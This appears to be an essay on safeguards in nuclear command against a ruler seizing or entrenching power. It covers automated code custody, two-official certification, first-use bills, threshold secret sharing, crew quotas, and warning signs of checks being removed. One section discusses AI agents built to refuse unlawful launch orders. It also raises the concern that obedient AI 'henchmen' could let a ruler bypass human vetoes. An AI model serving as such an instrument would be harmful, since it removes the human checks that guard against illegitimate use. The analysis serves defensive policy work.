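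Code management is the easiest of these jobs to automate, because much of it already consists of generating, storing and sending numbers. Few outsiders would notice the change. Yet the code system would determine whose orders the weapons accept, which is the central question in a disputed succession. Control of the codes could also influence people who have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that their success is inevitable. If every command post had received a message on the first morning of the August 1991 coup that the codes now belonged to Yanaev, many officers might have concluded that the coup had succeeded.

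If a ruler had every launch code but not custody of the warheads, guards who remained loyal to someone else could still disable them or refuse to release them. If he had custody but not the codes, he could deny the weapons to rivals and use them as bargaining chips, but could not easily fire them. Automating both custody and code-keeping would remove both limits, so the combination matters more to keeping him in power than automated launch does. Most of the governments' pledges concern the decision to use nuclear weapons or the steps around it, so a state could automate its guards and code-keepers without clearly breaking those pledges.

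### When officers side with the plotters

Officers who can withhold weapons from a usurper can also withhold them from a lawful president or give them to his enemies. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Machines that obeyed only the incumbent would have protected many lawful leaders from these coups, but also many unlawful ones.

A simple comparison shows what the balance depends on. Let *a* be how often plotters try to remove a lawful leader, *b* how often a leader tries to stay on unlawfully, and *h* the chance that human custodians support the lawful side in either case. Machines tied to the incumbent protect the lawful side in every case of the first kind and in none of the second. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, people do better than machines when:

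*h* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If plots are three times as common as rulers' unlawful attempts to stay in power, officers must choose correctly more than 75% of the time to be a better safeguard than obedient machines. If the two are equally common, the threshold is 50%. The threshold also depends on how much harm each does. If a ruler who entrenches himself behind obedient machines does three times as much damage as a successful group of plotters, because he is harder to remove later, the threshold falls from 75% to 50% even when plots are three times as common.

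According to Forethought, coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern has grown about elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. That shift makes human custodians more valuable. But the model assumes that the lawful side can always be identified, and in a real dispute the officers may sincerely disagree about which side that is. If they split, the two claimants could each hold some of the warheads, which may put the country in more danger than rule by either one.

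Unauthorised use is a separate risk. An officer with an assembled, unlocked weapon can start a war, whether or not he supports the president. An officer who can only withhold a code or keep a gate shut cannot start one, though he can leave the country unable to retaliate. A government can therefore take away its officers' ability to fire but leave them able to refuse. The case for human discretion is much stronger for refusing than for firing.

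The balance also differs between countries. Pakistan's army has overthrown civilian governments several times and runs the nuclear weapons, so a lock that only the prime minister could open might protect the lawful government better than the officers do. In the United States, no officer has ever seized the presidency, so a machine that accepted orders only from the incumbent would guard mainly against a danger that has been rare. It would also remove the people who would have to decide whose orders to follow if two people claimed to be president on 20 January.

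## Safeguards and the outward signs of their removal

A safeguard against a ruler works only if he cannot bypass it. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes how American launch orders go from the president through the Pentagon's war room directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and missiles. If the law required another official's consent but the war room could send the order without it, that official could not stop a launch by refusing.

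### A second signature

The political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman, both Columbia University professors, want two cabinet members to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Their proposal, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), would have the defence secretary certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could name someone to act for them.

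The proposal is meant to prevent two failures. In one, the president orders a strike without thinking it through and everyone obeys. In the other, officers refuse a presidential order on their own judgement, which Betts and Waxman think would badly damage civilian control of the military. With certification, an officer who held back an uncertified order would be following procedure.

The main objection to the rule is that it could delay a launch. *President and Bomb*, a longer version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, replies that the rule would not apply to retaliation and that alternates could sign for unavailable officials. It concedes that the rule could slow a pre-emptive strike on an enemy about to attack. But it is hard to tell in a crisis whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, so the article recommends improving conventional forces for that task instead,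 even though they might miss part of the enemy's arsenal. Some delay is also useful because it gives the vice president and cabinet time to remove an irrational president under the 25th Amendment.

The proposal does not name anyone to decide whether an enemy attack is under way. If the president decides, he can avoid the two signatures by claiming that an attack has begun. He can also dismiss both officials.

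In a disputed succession, a defence secretary who certified an order as valid would also be certifying who is president. That could help if everyone trusted the same secretary, but each claimant might appoint his own.

Other proposals choose different people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) proposes that the war room send a launch order only after two other high-level officials confirm it, which places the check at a point the order must pass through. An Arms Control Association survey of proposals includes one that requires agreement among the president, the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of the other two, but opponents would argue that the Constitution gives the Speaker, as a legislator, no part in commanding the forces. Another proposal in the survey would require the president to consult advisers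 but not to follow their advice, which would add a delay but no veto.

### Bills on first use

In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to bar presidents from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war (Whitlark, 2019). Senator Markey and six colleagues introduced the current Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, in January 2025. It would prohibit spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

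The objection about delay is stronger here, since Congress might take days to vote and a public debate would warn the enemy. Supporters can answer that a country that has not suffered a nuclear attack should have time to debate whether to start a nuclear war. But the bill also counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally has taken place. Read literally, this would forbid a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. It could also forbid retaliation if an attack had killed those two officials and nobody had yet taken over their duties. Congress could fix the second problem by naming alternates.

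*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which three House Democrats introduced that May, is closer to Betts and Waxman's plan. The defence secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The bill exempts declared wars, responses to a nuclear attack, and launches on warning.

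The bill's launch-on-warning exception applies when sensors detect "a missile" heading for American or allied territory, and it does not require the missile to be nuclear. One conventional missile fired at a NATO member would therefore seem to remove the need for certification. A summary from Rep. Scott Peters's office describes the exceptions more narrowly, as protecting the country's ability to defend itself and its allies from nuclear attack.

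| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Could the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general | Yes |
| House bill, May 2025 | Defence secretary | Yes |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Two other high-level officials | Depends on who they are |
| Option in the Arms Control Association's survey | Vice president and Speaker | No |
| Senate bill, January 2025 | Congress | No |

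In June 2026, the tracking site Congress Docket listed no action on the Senate bill since its introduction. The House certification bill was still in committee in September, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027.

The war with Iran has made the subject more urgent. In April 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists accused President Trump and his administration of making nuclear threats and called for a law against first use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. CBS News reports in *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress after the November elections. They could then bring such bills to a vote, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

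A president might also disregard the law. Trump ignored a resolution against the Iran war that Congress passed in June, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. That resolution had no legal force, so his ignoring it is weak evidence of how he would treat a statute. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, gives stronger evidence. It reports that the administration has rejected or refused to follow some limits in the 2026 defence act.

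The first-use bills prohibit spending, but the government has already paid for the missiles and the crews. In practice, a law would matter mostly by giving officers in the war room a clear reason to refuse. *President and Bomb* points out that an executive order could create the same procedure with less resistance. A president could waive it, but once two departments had built it into their routines, he would struggle to abolish it quickly without alarming people inside the government.

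### Splitting a code among several holders

A code that no single person knows in full would be harder to get around than a signature. The locks on some American weapons already allow two people to hold half a combination each. But the code is lost if either person dies, and knowing one half makes the rest easier to guess. Someone who knows six digits of a twelve-digit code has only a million possibilities left to try, instead of a trillion.

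Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems. Suppose the secret is 7. A trusted person picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0. Three officials each receive one other point on the line:

| Official | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Any two distinct points determine a line. A cannot find the slope alone, but A and C together can see that the height rises by 6 over two steps. The slope is therefore 3, and the height at *x* = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

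With ordinary whole numbers, a share can still reveal something about the secret. If A knows that the slope is positive, she knows the secret is below 10. Real schemes use finite fields, number systems with a limited set of values in which arithmetic wraps around like hours on a clock. In a system that wraps at 17, the three shares stay the same, but every secret from 0 to 16 is now consistent with A's share. For example, a secret of 12 would require a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which wraps around to 10. Since the slope was chosen at random, A's share tells her nothing about the secret.

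With a curve instead of a line, designers can require any number *k* of *n* holders to cooperate. Blocking the code then takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Suppose each of five holders has a 90% chance of surviving an attack and being reachable, and a 50% chance of obeying a wrongful order in peacetime.

| Holders needed, out of five | Code available after an attack | Wrongful order gets the code |
|---|---|---|
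| 1 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 | 92% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

Four of five looks like a reasonable compromise on these invented figures. The table assumes that each holder's chance of survival is independent of the others', so they would have to live and work far apart. If all five were in Washington, one warhead could destroy the code.

Delay is a harder problem because a lock, unlike a law, cannot exempt retaliation. If the war room keeps a complete code for use under attack, that code will also unlock the weapons for a first strike. The government could instead require the shares in every case and rely on submarines, which can survive an attack and wait for the holders to respond. But it would then risk losing its silo missiles before it could launch them. The scheme would be much less attractive to a country without submarines or other weapons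 likely to survive an attack.

The holders also have to be independent of the ruler, who could otherwise appoint five loyalists. The person who created the shares could keep a copy of the secret. Anyone who sees the code after the holders combine their shares will know it, so someone has to replace it after each use or exercise. A ruler who controls the warheads and their designers could have new locks fitted, though that would take time and involve many more people than a telephone call.

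### A minimum number of people

A legislature could also set by law how many people must take part in guarding, unlocking and launching the weapons. The US law on AI in nuclear command requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, but it does not specify how many people must be involved.

A useful law would set both a minimum number of people needed to launch and a maximum number of refusals needed to prevent a launch. A submarine and a Minuteman squadron each need four people to launch, so both would satisfy a law that only set a minimum of four, even though one refusal stops the submarine and it takes at least four to stop the squadron.

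The law would also have to cover ways to bypass these people. For example, if an aircraft can fire the missiles without the underground crews, the limits would have to apply to the aircraft too.

A law that preserved today's procedures would add no delay to a launch, though military planners would object that every required person slows retaliation and might be dead when the order comes. In Blair's timeline, the missile crews' part takes only about two minutes. Staffing requirements for storage sites take even less time, since those guards do their work long before a launch. To deal with a decapitation strike, the law could require several separate teams, each large enough to act alone. But a ruler would then need only one willing team, so extra teams weaken the veto, as backup command posts do.

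A government could also meet any quota with people who are afraid to refuse. The quota would be a stronger safeguard if the guards and the code-holders worked under different ministries, with fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse orders to break the law. They were especially concerned that governments could otherwise use AI "henchmen" that obeyed whoever commanded them. Their proposal was about AI agents in general, but it could apply to software that holds launch codes.

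Such software would be most dependable when applying narrow rules about facts it could check. If the Senate bill became law, the software could withhold a code for a first strike until it received an authenticated declaration of war from Congress. Judging whether a strike would kill too many civilians for its military value is much harder, and experienced lawyers disagree about it.

The software would work quickly, so delay is a less serious objection than a mistaken refusal. After a real attack, it might require a confirmation that nobody was left alive to send. A manual override would solve that problem, but whoever controlled it could also use it for an unlawful strike. If the override required several people with shares of a code, those people would be the main check and the software an additional one.

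The more basic problem is who can change the software. If the president's staff can install an update, they can install a version that carries out unlawful orders. Designers could make the machine reject any update without digital signatures from, say, four of five independent bodies, such as the defence department, a court, a congressional office and two laboratories. A 30-day waiting period would also give people time to object, much as the Minuteman timer gives other crews time to block a single launch vote.

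A waiting period for updates is dangerous if engineers find a flaw that an enemy could exploit tomorrow. The rules could allow urgent updates that only make the machine reject more orders, but a saboteur could use one to disable the whole arsenal. Officials would have to decide whether preventing a ruler from quickly corrupting the machine is worth delaying repairs.

### Signs that someone is removing the checks

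A ruler who wanted to weaken these safeguards would probably not announce it. Outsiders might notice some of the changes below, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer launch crews or guards | Better communications and sensors, the closure of old sites, or budget cuts | New rules that also let fewer people launch |
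| Codes or warheads moved to a unit loyal to one person | Protecting a lawful leader from a coup, or weapons from local unrest | A move shortly before a disputed election or the end of a term |
| Officers dismissed for asking questions | A need for crews who will respond reliably, or misconduct unrelated to the questions | Several dismissals in the war room or among military lawyers, without stated reasons |
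| Doctrine that no longer mentions human approval | Shorter drafting, or a threat meant to deter | Exercises that leave out the people who used to take part |
| Pledges left to lapse | A failed conference, or a dispute about something else | A refusal to repeat the pledge in national policy |

Russia's reforms after the 1991 coup show how hard the second sign is to interpret. Putting presidential communications under people who answered only to the president protected him from being cut off again, but also made the system more dependent on those people.

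Custody can also pass between organisations for mundane reasons, as when the Atomic Energy Commission gave up its last warheads in 1967, partly to save money.

Two American developments in 2026 illustrate the signs involving dismissals and doctrine. War on the Rocks reports that Defence Secretary Hegseth plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%. The cut could just remove surplus headquarters jobs. To judge its effect on nuclear command, an outsider would need to know whether it reached Strategic Command, the war room and the lawyers who advise them. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* reports that the Pentagon is revising its nuclear guidance to emphasise smaller weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, defends this as giving the president "credible, rational nuclear options". The change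 might make nuclear use more likely, but the article does not suggest that it would remove a person from the launch procedure.

Several signs together are better evidence than one. Suppose 1% of governments are removing nuclear checks to keep a ruler in power, and a given sign appears in 60% of those governments and 20% of the others. Seeing one sign raises the probability that a government is doing this from 1% to about 3%. Seeing three such signs raises it to about 21% if they are independent. But signs often have a common cause. A large budget cut might close launch centres, reduce the guard force and retire officers in the same year. Together, these changes would be only slightly better evidence than one of them.

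### Fewer launch centres under Sentinel

The United States plans to replace its Minuteman missiles with the Sentinel missile. The Minuteman force has 45 launch centres, five for each of its nine squadrons. In 2023 the Air Force planned to have 24 for Sentinel, but it has since had to restructure the programme because of rising costs, so the final number may differ. The programme is still going ahead, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists $4.6 billion for it in both the administration's 2027 request and the House committee's version.

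If each centre still had two officers, the number on duty would fall from 90 to 48. This drop has an obvious innocent explanation, although it looks like the first sign in the table. The present centres date from the 1960s, each needs guards and support staff on the surface, and modern networks could let one centre control missiles over a wider area.

The number of centres is a poor guide to the strength of the officers' veto unless the voting rule is also known. If each officer independently refuses with probability 0.3, as in the earlier model, a squadron's missiles would be launched about 80% of the time under today's arrangement. Suppose instead that the 24 centres were divided equally among the three missile bases, so that eight crews shared control of each base's missiles. The figure would rise to 96% if any two crews could launch, but fall to 61% if four had to vote for launch and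 34% if five did.

The same reduction in crews could therefore weaken or strengthen the veto. To find out which, a congressional committee would need to ask how many votes Sentinel requires, whether one crew can ever launch alone, how many crews can block a launch, and who can change these settings.

### Secrecy, declarations and inspections

Satellites can photograph new fences at a storage site and trucks leaving it, and journalists can report a general's dismissal, but neither can detect the transfer of a code from one office to another. The changes most useful to a would-be entrencher are therefore the ones outsiders are least likely to notice. The public may not know how even a long-standing safeguard works. If Blair is right about the Minuteman panel, the American public did not know for about 15 years that one of the locks on its missiles had no effect.

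Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy with a list of everyone who could stop a launch would know whom to kill, bribe or threaten. But a government could disclose how many people a launch requires without naming them or saying where they work, and it could give the details to a few legislators in private.

Foreign inspectors could confirm some of what a government declared, though the existing arrangements are weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired early in 2026, as the Arms Control Association notes. It let each side check how many warheads the other had on selected missiles. Inspectors could in principle also count launch centres and watch a crew demonstrate its procedure with a training code. They could not easily confirm that the same procedure would apply in a war, or that no second set of codes existed. Arms Control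 Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards, but inspectors would have the most difficulty checking the most important ones.

For software, a government could give a legislative committee a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from the program that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. The committee could compare it with a new fingerprint every few months without seeing the code. A match would show that the copy on file had not changed, but not that the program had been safe to begin with or that the command centre was running that copy. To check what the command centre was running, the committee's own technicians would have to take the fingerprint from the working machine.

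Domestic oversight is likely to be more useful than foreign inspection, because a legislative committee can question officers under oath, withhold money and protect those who report a change. A law could require the government to tell the committee within days whenever it reduced the number of people needed to launch or increased the number of refusals needed to stop a launch. A president could lie, but the officers preparing the reports would have to lie too, and any of them could expose it. Such oversight requires a legislature independent of the ruler, which China and North Korea lack, so outsiders monitoring those countries would still have to rely mostly on satellite images, official texts, defectors and changes in who holds office.
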